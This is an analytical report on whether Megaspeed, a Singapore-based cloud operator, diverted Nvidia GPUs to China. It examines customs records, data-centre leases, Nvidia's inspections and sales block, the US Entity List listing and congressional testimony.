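Megaspeed's registered office is in the Ocean Financial Centre, a tower in Singapore's business district. Reporters from The Straits Times saw no activity there in October 2025. Senator Cotton's office, summarising the New York Times investigation, describes near-empty offices in Singapore and Malaysia whose few employees rarely saw the executives. The chief executive, James Tan, a Singaporean, lived in Shanghai.

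An empty office is weaker evidence against Megaspeed than it was against Hao Global, because a cloud operator that rents space in other companies' data centres can leave the power and cooling to them. If Caixin is right that most of Megaspeed's staff were in China, that would also explain the quiet offices, but it would make it harder to believe that the business was independent of China.

Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, tried to assess Megaspeed's service for their ratings of cloud providers but could not gain access. In *MegaSpeed*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel identify Alibaba as the company's primary customer and say they have tracked a "massive buildout" in Malaysia. An operator with one very large customer may have no capacity to offer anyone else, but then no other users can confirm that its machines are running.

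The data-centre space described in the records is large enough to fit the orders. In May 2025 Megaspeed agreed to take 96 megawatts of capacity from YTL DC South in Malaysia for seven years, for $897 million. A proposed $781 million deal with Computility Technology would have added 100 megawatts in 2026. Smaller leases with Bridge Data Centres, GDS and Brightray Science were worth $241 million together. At roughly 130 kilowatts each, the 1,055 racks in Apex's last two batches would need about 137 megawatts before cooling. Unlike Company-1 in the Super Micro case, which allegedly relied on false leases, Megaspeed evidently dealt with real landlords. Bain Capital's data-centre business has since removed Megaspeed as a tenant, according to Tom's Hardware.

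Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. The Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) reports that the company announced an internal investigation in November 2026. It has also hired an American law firm to review its compliance and make a complete inventory of its GPUs, according to Cheong's *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (2026). Because Megaspeed is paying for the inventory, outsiders will have more reason to trust the results if they can compare the serial numbers with its suppliers' records and test the machines. A person familiar with the company told Caixin that by 2026 no audit firm in Singapore would take it as a client.

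## Megaspeed: chips imported and chips accounted for

Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 GPUs, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg analysis of customs records published in December 2025. Nvidia staff who visited Megaspeed's data centres had seen far fewer of the newest GPUs than the records implied. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the hardware, partly by checking warehouses, but it would not tell Bloomberg how many GPUs were in them.

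### From customs records to a chip count

Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) summarises Bloomberg's analysis of records from Malaysia and Indonesia compiled by the firm Big Trade Data. More than half of the GPUs were Blackwells. Most of those arrived more than six months before the article appeared, and another batch followed in November.

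A customs entry usually names the importer and supplier, describes the goods, and gives a quantity and a declared value. If the description identifies a server model, an analyst can count the GPUs by multiplying the number of servers by the GPUs in each. For example, 100 eight-GPU servers contain 800 GPUs. If the description is vague, the analyst has to estimate the number by dividing the declared value by a likely price.

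The estimated number of GPUs depends heavily on the price used. The contract records that Reuters reviewed, as listed by The Straits Times, include orders by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, for 6,516 H100 and H200 servers at about $1.59 billion, or roughly $30,500 per GPU. Speedmatrix also ordered 249 racks of GB300s, a later Blackwell model, for $804 million, or about $44,850 per GPU at 72 GPUs to a rack. $4.6 billion would buy about 151,000 GPUs at the H100 and H200 price, or about 103,000 at the GB300 price.

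Bloomberg's count lies between the two but is higher than these prices would suggest. At these prices, 136,000 GPUs split equally between the older servers and GB300s would have cost about $5.1 billion, and more than half of the imports were Blackwells. The earlier Blackwells may have been cheaper than GB300s, or importers may have declared less than the contract price. The count could also be somewhat too high.

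A count based on import records can be too high because a server may appear twice if it leaves Malaysia for repair and comes back, or if it moves from Malaysia to Indonesia. Nvidia builds its GB300 racks from boards that join one central processor to two GPUs, so an entry for one "GB300" could mean one GPU or two. The count can also be too low, because an analyst can miss vaguely described shipments, and the Malaysian and Indonesian records would not cover hardware sent straight to Thailand. In its own study, C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, which avoided most false matches but missed other chips. Import records also don't show what Megaspeed later resold or shipped elsewhere.

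In October 2025, two months before Bloomberg's analysis, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used ImportGenius, another trade-data platform, and found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had bought nearly $2 billion of advanced Nvidia products. This lower figure is compatible with Bloomberg's, which also covered Indonesia and the November shipments, but these differences may not explain the whole gap. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) gives a range of $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion.

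Cryptopolitan reports that Megaspeed completed most of its GPU purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to apply. If "most" means more than half by value, the company bought at least $2.3 billion of hardware in those weeks. Notebookcheck's *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny* puts the whole country's GPU imports for April 2025 at a record $2.74 billion. Megaspeed's purchases would therefore have made up a large part of the national surge. A cloud operator that expected to lose its supply had good reason to buy GPUs before it had anywhere to install them, but a smuggler would also have had reason to buy before the deadline.

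### What inspectors saw

BIS inspected Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in late 2024 and reportedly found Nvidia servers and GPUs still sealed in their crates. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*, which draws on the New York Times investigation, calls this unusual for an AI data centre and suggests that the equipment might have been awaiting re-export. The crates alone are weak evidence, since new servers have to be stored somewhere until technicians install them. It would be stronger evidence if the same machines were still in crates months later, or had left the site. The inspection also came before the large purchases of spring 2025, so it could not help locate most of the Blackwells.

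Nvidia carried out its own checks in 2025 and told Bloomberg in mid-November that the GPUs its partners had shipped to Megaspeed "are where they are supposed to be". But inventory details it shared with American officials show that its staff had seen only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres.

Bloomberg's count implies that Megaspeed had imported at least 68,000 Blackwells by the end of that month. About 17,500 of them arrived in November, perhaps after the visits. The other roughly 50,000 had arrived earlier, and nearly all of those were somewhere other than the data centres Nvidia visited.

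In December, Nvidia said it had also inspected separate warehouses. A company official said the hardware there had not gone to China but would not say whether the quantities matched what was missing from the data centres. Nvidia also said it had identified "substantially" all of the products, a weaker claim than its November statement. If even 2 per cent of the 136,000 GPUs were unaccounted for, they would fill 340 servers. Nvidia said it planned to visit again.

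Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of them said they held no Megaspeed hardware, according to later Bloomberg reporting summarised in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg on the discrepancy. Another company may have leased the space on Megaspeed's behalf, so an operator might not have known whose servers it housed. Megaspeed could also have moved the machines between Nvidia's visit and Bloomberg's enquiry. If neither happened, Nvidia gave the government a wrong list of sites, and its other assurances deserve less trust.

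Cryptopolitan adds that the sites Nvidia described to Washington did not match those Megaspeed described, either publicly or privately. An inspector needs a complete list of sites to start from, and here there were at least three versions, though a cloud company can have a commercial reason to keep some sites confidential.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees on 2 December 2026 that Megaspeed had also denied Nvidia access to its Malaysian facilities for compliance checks, and that he had then put the company on a "no-sell" list. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) reports the testimony, and Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), based on the full transcript, dates the block to October 2025. So no more than about six weeks after Megaspeed turned Nvidia's staff away, Nvidia was assuring Bloomberg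 that the GPUs were in place. That assurance went further than Nvidia's evidence, unless Megaspeed let the staff in later or had refused access to only some of the sites.

Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, according to the headline of CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). That can be true even if it turned Nvidia away, because a company can admit government officials without admitting a supplier.

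Teter told the committees that Nvidia's products have no "inherent tracking mechanism", so the company could not look up where the GPUs were. Teter compared them with Dell laptops and Toyota trucks, whose makers do not know where they all end up. But laptops and trucks go to millions of buyers, while one customer had about 136,000 of these GPUs and was supposed to keep them in a small number of buildings.

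### What the 50,000-unit shortfall measures

Nvidia also gave American officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. Bloomberg found that this count was 50,000 units short, according to Stanciuc. The shortfall is a difference between records and does not mean that inspectors failed to find 50,000 GPUs. If Bloomberg was comparing Nvidia's count with Bloomberg's own total of 136,000, Nvidia had counted about 86,000.

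An incomplete sales count could undermine the inspections. Staff with a list of 86,000 GPUs could find every one and honestly report that everything was in place, while 50,000 others were never on the list. This shortfall is close to the number of earlier Blackwells that were mostly absent from the data centres. They may be the same chips, but the similarity could be a coincidence.

Timing may explain part of the difference. If Nvidia compiled its count before November 2025, the 17,544 GB300s that arrived that month would account for about a third of the gap. Nvidia's partners may also have sold some servers to distributors that resold them to Megaspeed, in which case Nvidia's records would list only the distributor. Concealment could produce the same gap, and prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that a senior employee tried to hide Megaspeed behind another buyer's name.

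Epoch AI reads Bloomberg's reporting as pointing to tens of thousands of missing chips, and its smuggling estimate attributes about 111,000 H100-equivalents to Megaspeed. One Blackwell GPU in these racks is worth about 2.5 H100s, so that would be about 44,000 Blackwells, close to the number outside the data centres in late 2025. If Epoch AI derived its estimate from that number, the estimate includes any GPUs that Nvidia counted in warehouses, which is a good reason for its lower bound of zero.

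### Turning 136,000 GPUs into megawatts

Electricity supply offers another check on the imports, but counting only the GPUs' rated power is misleading. Nvidia rates one H100 at up to 700 watts, so 136,000 of them would need about 95 megawatts. Megaspeed's largest known lease, with YTL DC South in Malaysia, is for 96 megawatts, which could make it seem that one building could hold them all.

But a GPU server also powers central processors, memory, fans and network equipment. Nvidia's specifications list a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for its eight-GPU DGX H100 server, or about 1.28 kilowatts per GPU. A 72-GPU Blackwell rack uses roughly 130 kilowatts, or about 1.81 kilowatts per GPU.

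Cooling and electrical losses add to the total. Singapore's target is for data centres to use at most 1.3 times the power their computers need, and the last column of the table is calculated with that ratio. Many data centres in hot climates use more.

| Assumed hardware | Power per GPU | 136,000 GPUs | With cooling and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All H100s or H200s in eight-GPU servers | 1.28 kW | 173 MW | 225 MW |
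| Half H100s or H200s, half Blackwells in racks | 1.54 kW | 210 MW | 272 MW |
| All Blackwells in racks | 1.81 kW | 246 MW | 319 MW |

Bloomberg's finding that more than half the chips were Blackwells suggests at least 210 megawatts before cooling. These are maximum figures, and servers usually draw less. Operators still have to reserve nearly the full amount, because thousands of GPUs working on the same training job can all draw high power at once.

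Landlords normally quote the power available for a tenant's own equipment and provide cooling in addition, so the fair comparison with Megaspeed's leases is probably the power figure that excludes cooling.

Capacity figures are available for two of the known leases. Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts from DayOne Data Centers, a Singapore-based operator, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Together with the 96 megawatts from YTL, the total is 114 megawatts. DayOne told lenders in late November 2026 that it was cutting ties with Speedmatrix, after Washington blacklisted the company.

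The Reuters records also list leases with Bridge Data Centres for $122 million, GDS for $66 million and Brightray Science for $53 million, without stating their capacity. DayOne used to be the international arm of GDS, so the $66 million lease may cover the same 18 megawatts. If it does, Megaspeed paid about $3.7 million per megawatt over the whole lease. At that price, the Bridge and Brightray leases would add about 33 and 14 megawatts. The three leases would then total about 66 megawatts, or about 162 with YTL. This estimate is rough because the leases may differ in length and the price of space varies.

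Even 162 megawatts is less than the lowest figure in the table and well below the 210 megawatts estimated from the mix of chips. Megaspeed also planned a project in Indonesia, but the 625 systems in the Reuters entry would add only about 6 megawatts if they were eight-GPU servers. Unless the company had large sites that do not appear in these records, it could not have been running all 136,000 GPUs in November 2025. The proposed 100-megawatt deal with Computility Technology would have brought the total to about 262 megawatts, enough even for the all-Blackwell case, but Computility was to deliver the space in two phases during 2026.

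The estimate also suggests which hardware was running. The 6,516 H100 and H200 servers in Speedmatrix's largest orders would need about 66 megawatts, the same as the estimate for the three smaller leases. The roughly 50,000 Blackwells that arrived before November would need about 90 megawatts, a little less than the YTL lease provides. Megaspeed signed that lease in May 2025, the month its rush of purchases ended.

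The known contracts fit an innocent explanation quite well. Megaspeed could have filled its smaller sites with H100s and H200s, bought Blackwells early because of the expected rule, and stored them until YTL's building was ready. Inspectors would then have seen only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. The close matches depend on an estimated price per megawatt and on orders that Reuters could not confirm were fulfilled, so they show only that this explanation is possible.

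### The GB300s that arrived after Nvidia's ban

Stanciuc reports that Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. An Nvidia spokesman told *The Wall Street Journal* that Nvidia had banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June. Teter testified that the block came in October, which is also before the GB300s reached Malaysia.

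The spokesman said that since the ban, the Commerce Department has allowed Nvidia to send parts and replacement components to Megaspeed. Repairs can hardly explain this shipment, because no cloud operator needs 17,544 spare GPUs. At 72 GPUs to a rack, they would fill almost 244 racks.

The shipment looks much more like the delivery of an order that Reuters found in Megaspeed's records. In July 2025, Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 racks, which would hold 17,928 GPUs, from Aivres Systems. The imports and the order both work out at about $44,850 per GPU, and the imports account for 98 per cent of the quantity ordered. Bloomberg reported the shipment three weeks before Reuters published the order.

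The small remainder may also have an ordinary cause. Each of these racks contains 18 trays of four GPUs, so the imports equal exactly 4,386 trays, while the full order would need 4,482. Aivres may have sent the other 96 trays separately, or the customs analysis may have missed them.

Aivres accepted Megaspeed's $804 million order in July. If Nvidia's ban began in June, Megaspeed was already banned when it placed the order. If the ban began in October, the failure was not stopping the delivery. Aivres may already have had the GPUs by the time Nvidia acted, and the ban would have worked only if Aivres complied with it or Nvidia withheld the supply.

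The import was not necessarily illegal, since shipments to Malaysia did not yet generally need a US licence. An entry in Malaysian customs records is evidence that the hardware arrived there. The order also matches the supplementary agreement with Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, which required Megaspeed to deliver the capacity by 28 February 2026. Megaspeed had about three months to install the racks, which would have needed about 32 megawatts of power.

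If Megaspeed kept to that schedule, 17,544 GB300s should have been running in known buildings by March 2026. The November shipment is a good test of the whole business because it has a known customer, a likely supplier and a delivery date, and Aivres should have the serial numbers.

### Testing the innocent explanations

A delay in preparing data centres is the best-supported innocent explanation for the gap in late 2025. Megaspeed had bought Blackwells quickly and had signed for enough space to run them later. The YTL agreement required a $300 million bank guarantee, according to The Straits Times, which suggests the agreement was not just for show. But the published entry gives the date of the agreement, not when the building would be ready. Delay also becomes a less convincing explanation as time passes, and by December 2026 the spring purchases were more than 18 months old.

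If the data centres were late, the GPUs had to be in storage. One large warehouse could hold 50,000 Blackwells, which would fill about 700 racks. Leaving them idle would be costly, however, because they cost well over $1 billion and newer models were reducing their value. Nvidia's warehouse inspections give some support to the storage explanation, but without a count they do not show whether storage accounts for 5,000 missing GPUs or 50,000. The replicas in the Super Micro case also raise the question of whether Nvidia's staff opened the boxes and tested the machines.

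Undisclosed leases could also account for much of the gap. The public did not learn of the YTL agreement until Reuters published its records in December 2026, and that lease alone was large enough for nearly all of the earlier Blackwells. A hidden site of that size would need about 90 megawatts, and its landlord and electricity supplier would know about it. Apex would also know if the machines were running, because it was supposed to be using them. Its service invoices and records of computing jobs would help distinguish working GPUs from those that were in storage or had left.

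Lawful resale fits the evidence less well. Malaysia's trade ministry says Speedmatrix imported the hardware for its own use, and Nvidia has described the GPUs as still in place. If Megaspeed had sold tens of thousands of them to permitted buyers, it could have produced the contracts and ended much of the suspicion. The only server sale listed in the Reuters factbox was within the group and covered 200 H200 servers, with only 1,600 GPUs.

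Double counting could explain only part of the gap. Even if the customs analysis had counted every Blackwell that arrived before November twice, there would still have been about 25,000, several times as many as Nvidia's staff saw in the data centres. The customs count for the GB300 shipment can be compared with a contract, and there is no sign there of an error large enough to close the gap.

Nvidia's own account of the warehouses therefore rules out the simplest defence, that all the GPUs were installed in the data centres it visited in 2025. Late construction and storage could still together explain the whole gap. Bloomberg had found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China when it published its analysis, according to Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). AsiaOne reports that the contract records Reuters reviewed later do not show hardware reaching China either.

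Two Chinese companies installed Nvidia Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Bloomberg had already found a Chinese company there that used Megaspeed's branding and advertised jobs working on restricted Nvidia GPUs. In a 2024 presentation in Mandarin, Megaspeed had also boasted of a very large computing cluster in "a specific area" without saying where.

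The New York Times separately traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to companies tied to Huang, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026). At eight GPUs each, they would hold about 3,200 GPUs, or just over 2 per cent of Megaspeed's recorded imports. Even if they all came from Megaspeed, they would explain only a small part of the gap. To confirm that they did, investigators would need to match serial numbers from the Shanghai machines with those on Megaspeed's purchases.

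## Megaspeed: the investigations and the delay before blacklisting

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, about a year before the company made most of its GPU purchases. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start to May 2024. Commerce did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, and Treasury officials, senators and Nvidia's critics have since argued over why it waited so long.

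### Two inquiries that began separately

The main official timeline comes from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, which the Department of Justice (2026) published in mid-November. Commerce opened its inquiry after its monitoring for semiconductor diversion found suspicious activity, which the departments do not describe. Late that year, BIS officials visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre and reportedly found servers still in their crates.

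Most sales to Megaspeed needed no licence at the time, so Commerce could not stop them by refusing one. It could instead have put Megaspeed on the Entity List, the BIS list of companies that suppliers need a licence to sell to. It could also have sent suppliers an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received such a letter about Megaspeed (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Commerce may not have had enough evidence in 2024 to take either step.

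In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service began their own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the country first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June, so for four months, including the rush of purchases before 15 May, Singapore was investigating the company without knowing that the United States was too. Singapore could question the company's officers, but it later complained that it lacked records from Nvidia and the server makers, which the Americans could demand.

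In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The request did not require Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed, but from then on Nvidia knew that investigators were looking at one of its largest customers in the region.

BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed on 24 June and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Singapore calls the check voluntary. Its police also interviewed Huang that day for their own case and impounded her passport. If the agents visited only Megaspeed's Singapore premises, they could have seen few of its servers, because the ministry says the machines under investigation had gone on to Malaysia. Neither government's account gives the result of the check.

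In February 2026 the Singapore police concluded that they did not have enough evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for misleading them about her role and barred her from returning to Singapore. They gave back her passport on 26 February, and she left the same day. Singapore had held the passport for eight months, during which American prosecutors could have sought her extradition if they had been ready to charge her. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, but none of the six has been in the country since February 2025.

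### Nvidia's lawyer and the investigators

In 2025, Jensen Huang and two senior Nvidia executives met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer and discussed the Singapore investigation, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, learned of the meeting by email and understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on".

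Teter spoke to the Megaspeed lawyer and Alice Huang, then to Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS. Kessler directed him to the enforcement officials, who reportedly told him it would be "highly unusual" to give him information about an ongoing investigation. When the committee asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted this done as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility".

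The Taiwanese news site Newtalk dates Teter's approach to August 2025. According to yam News, another Taiwanese site, The New York Times reported that Commerce then halted its inquiry and passed it to the Justice Department because Teter had told the investigators he had a senior official's approval. Commerce officials denied that anyone senior had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or had interfered in their work.

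The joint statement presents the transfer as a normal step after the June check. According to a third account, EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request.

All three accounts could be partly true. The departments give no date for the transfer, so Teter's approach could have prompted it. The order of events does not prove that it did, since prosecutors often ask a regulator to stand back from a criminal case. The Justice Department can charge people for past shipments, but restricting future ones is Commerce's job. If Commerce did nothing more about Megaspeed after the transfer while it waited for prosecutors, suppliers could keep selling to the company.

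### When Nvidia stopped selling

Nvidia says it blocked Megaspeed in June 2025, and the joint statement gives the same month, while Teter testified that he directed the block in October. Reports of Jensen Huang's Senate testimony on 3 December 2026 also differ. Forlini reports that he dated the block to July, while The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026) puts it in June.

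October is the best-supported date, because Teter made the decision himself and spoke under oath. The joint statement may not be independent support for June. Teter revealed that Nvidia had not told the government about the block, according to *Nvidia didn’t tell US government it put Megaspeed on its no-sell list* (Zimmermann, 2026), so Commerce probably got the date from Nvidia later.

Nvidia may have held back some sales in the summer and imposed a formal block in October, which would make each date partly right. Its internal records should show whether this happened. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has asked for all of Nvidia's records on Megaspeed, including emails and compliance reports. He gave Nvidia until 10 December to confirm that it had told staff to assemble them.

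If the block began in June, Nvidia acted within weeks of the government's request for sales records. If it began in October, Nvidia took about five months, then gave the public a date that made its response look much quicker.

Either way, the block may have had little effect. Megaspeed bought its machines from server makers, and Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told them about it. If Nvidia did not tell Aivres, that would explain how the large GB300 shipment could reach Malaysia in November 2025. Teter said Nvidia had also blocked Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's main hardware buyer, but a server maker that did not know this would have had no reason to refuse Speedmatrix's orders.

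Nvidia's silence also kept useful evidence from Commerce. According to Jensen Huang, Nvidia imposed the block because Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff look inside some boxes. If Nvidia had reported the refusal promptly, a BIS inspector could have asked to open those boxes.

Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell GPUs as a sign of smuggling. Fifty GPUs would not fill one 72-GPU rack, and a customer with more than 100,000 could easily lose track of that many in its paperwork. A refusal to open boxes is harder to excuse, because opening them would have resolved the doubt in minutes.

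### The Entity List rule

On 23 November 2026, BIS filed the rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List and applied it the same day, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026). Publication in the Federal Register was scheduled for 25 November.

Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the listing, in which BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were already involved in diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorised users or uses, or would become involved. Under that wording, BIS could list a company that had not yet diverted anything. BIS did not find that diversion had happened or identify any chips, sites or end users, so the listing adds no public evidence about the missing GPUs.

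The other six companies are Speedmatrix, PT Megaspeed International, MSFusion, Swiftdata, Megaspeed (Thailand) and Apex Enterprise Solutions. Apex is the Alibaba subsidiary that paid Megaspeed in advance for computing power, though news reports described all six companies as Megaspeed affiliates. The BIS rule does not name Apex's parent. Alibaba says it will pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights and reputation.

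BIS had reason to name each subsidiary because it had suspended a rule that automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. It published the rule in September 2025, then suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). If Commerce had listed only Megaspeed during that year, Speedmatrix could have kept buying. Naming a company also avoids disputes about who owns it, which has been hard to establish for this group.

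*Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) describes the listing as barring Megaspeed from American-made semiconductors, but strictly it creates a licence requirement. Anyone who wants to send the seven companies an item covered by the Export Administration Regulations must apply to BIS, which will review the application with a presumption of denial.

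The listing added less to the controls on advanced chips than it would have a year earlier, because BIS had begun requiring licences to ship them to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand four days before. But the Entity List requirement covers every item subject to the regulations, including ordinary spare parts and software. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that listed companies also struggle to get updates for equipment they already run. Nvidia had been sending Megaspeed replacement parts with Commerce's permission, and further shipments would now have to pass the stricter Entity List test.

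The listing may also reduce the value of Apex's security over Speedmatrix's equipment, because BIS would now apply a presumption of denial to any licence application for Apex to take possession of the servers.

The listing cannot recover hardware that Megaspeed already has. It does not transfer ownership of the servers or give BIS new power to enter a data centre in Malaysia. If some of the unaccounted-for GPUs left before November 2026, the listing came too late to stop them. The companies also now have less to lose by refusing an inspection. The machines still in Malaysia may become less useful as parts fail, but that could take years.

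### Why Commerce took 17 months after the check

Senator Pete Ricketts, who had pressed for the listing, welcomed it but said Commerce still had to explain to Congress why it had taken so long. He said the State, Treasury and War departments had supported the listing. Stanciuc reports that four departments had wanted Megaspeed listed for months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "commerce has the pen".

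Commerce had no formal veto over additions to the list. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense (now also called War) and Energy decides on them, with Treasury joining where appropriate. According to the Federal Register, the committee needs only a majority to add a company but must agree unanimously to remove one. If Treasury took part, it could have joined State and Defense to outvote Commerce and Energy three to two. But Commerce chairs the committee and BIS publishes the rules, so a majority may be of little use if Commerce does not put a proposal forward. This is probably what Bessent meant by the pen. It is unclear from public accounts whether the committee voted on Megaspeed before November 2026.

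Axios reported that Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the delay at a White House meeting in November. The Commerce Department says this never happened. Senator Maria Cantwell has also challenged the department's handling of the restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

In the joint statement, Commerce and Justice defended their record by citing 17 people charged in six other or related smuggling investigations. Those charges do not explain why Megaspeed stayed off the list. A wish to keep an investigation secret does not explain it either, at least after June 2025, when agents interviewed the company's chief executive. Prosecutors may have wanted Megaspeed to keep trading while they gathered evidence, but the departments did not give this as a reason.

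The delay may have allowed the November 2025 shipment to go ahead. If Megaspeed and Speedmatrix had been on the Entity List by that summer, the supplier would have needed a licence to send them the GB300s, and BIS would probably have refused it. The purchases of spring 2025 are a weaker argument against Commerce, because it would have had to act before the end-use check, based largely on suspicious activity and some crates, to stop them.

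An "is informed" letter might have been a quicker compromise, because Commerce could have sent one to Nvidia and the main server makers without publicly deciding that Megaspeed was a risk. Scott has asked Commerce for a list of every such letter since January 2025. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to know why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns. Nvidia can fairly say that it had no formal instruction to stop, but a claim that it had no warning is less convincing, since officials asked for its Megaspeed records in May 2025.

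### Jensen Huang before Congress

Jensen Huang answered questions from two House committees in private for 11 hours on 1 December 2026. In his prepared statement, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Meeks said afterwards that Huang had accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, which Huang had previously denied.

Two days later, Huang publicly told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it", meaning finished servers. This was a significant change from Nvidia's earlier denials, but it was not an admission about Megaspeed, since he could believe that Nvidia servers were being smuggled without believing that Megaspeed was smuggling them.

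Jensen Huang planned to tell the senators that Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to anyone who diverted them to China, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). This defence leaves open whether Nvidia should have known. A customer that refuses to open boxes gives its supplier a reason to doubt it, so the timing of the block also matters. Sales before the refusal are easier to defend than any that Nvidia allowed afterwards.

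Huang told the senators that Megaspeed had been "unwilling" to let Nvidia's compliance staff inspect certain boxes during a visit. He said Teter had decided on the block and told him afterwards. He did not know whether Nvidia had informed Commerce, but promised to find out.

Senators found this hard to accept. Ricketts pointed out that Huang had apparently been unable to tell the House committees that Tuesday why Nvidia had stopped selling to one of its largest regional customers. Huang replied that he had learned the reason only that week. By Forlini's count, Huang said more than 50 times during the hearing that he did not know or recall something.

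Teter had told the House committees that he informed Huang of the block "right away", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026). Huang could not recall when he had heard. Both accounts could be true if Teter told him about the block without explaining it, though it would then be surprising that Huang, the chief executive, did not ask why.

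Huang testified that he had a relationship with Alice Huang from late 2024 to early 2026, a period that includes the records request, the sales block and Teter's approach to BIS. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto said his security clearance had required him to report the relationship, and he answered that his lawyers had advised him not to.

Several news organisations have reported that American officials suspected Alice Huang of spying for China. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), unnamed sources told Reuters that the evidence suggested she was probably someone who shared information rather than a trained spy. Reuters could not verify the reports of espionage, and Beijing rejects them. Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage. Even if the suspicion were correct, it would not establish where Megaspeed's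 servers went.

John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, the Republican chairs of the two House committees, released the full transcript of Teter's interview on 7 December. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026), they said there were "real questions" about whether Nvidia had maintained basic systems for complying with export controls.

Parts of Teter's testimony support that concern. The first worry he could recall hearing inside Nvidia about diversion to China probably involved Super Micro and dated from 2025, about two years after CNAS published its first estimate of chip smuggling. But he also said Nvidia had blocked several Super Micro deals after looking into who would buy the servers, so its checks sometimes worked.

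Teter also gave evidence on licensed sales. Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to sell them H200s through two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that reports had described as fronts. When the committee asked about the risk of smuggling, Teter questioned whether diversion within China mattered. It could matter a good deal if BIS had licensed the chips for one Chinese user and they went to another.

Nvidia's board is conducting its own investigation, which covers possible export-control violations. On 4 December the company disclosed that it could not file its quarterly report on time and that the outcomes of some earlier whistleblower reports had not reached the right people. Those reports concerned a former Nvidia executive, and Nvidia did not link them to Megaspeed in the published details. The board is also examining that executive's relationship with a former Super Micro executive.

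### What the Justice Department has said about Nvidia

Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 6 December that the Justice Department had "absolutely" no evidence that Huang or Nvidia had committed a crime, according to ABC News' *Blanche* (2026). President Trump had gone further and called Huang "exonerated". Blanche, however, said that anyone at Nvidia would face charges if the department learned they had committed a crime, according to Ma's *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'* (2026).

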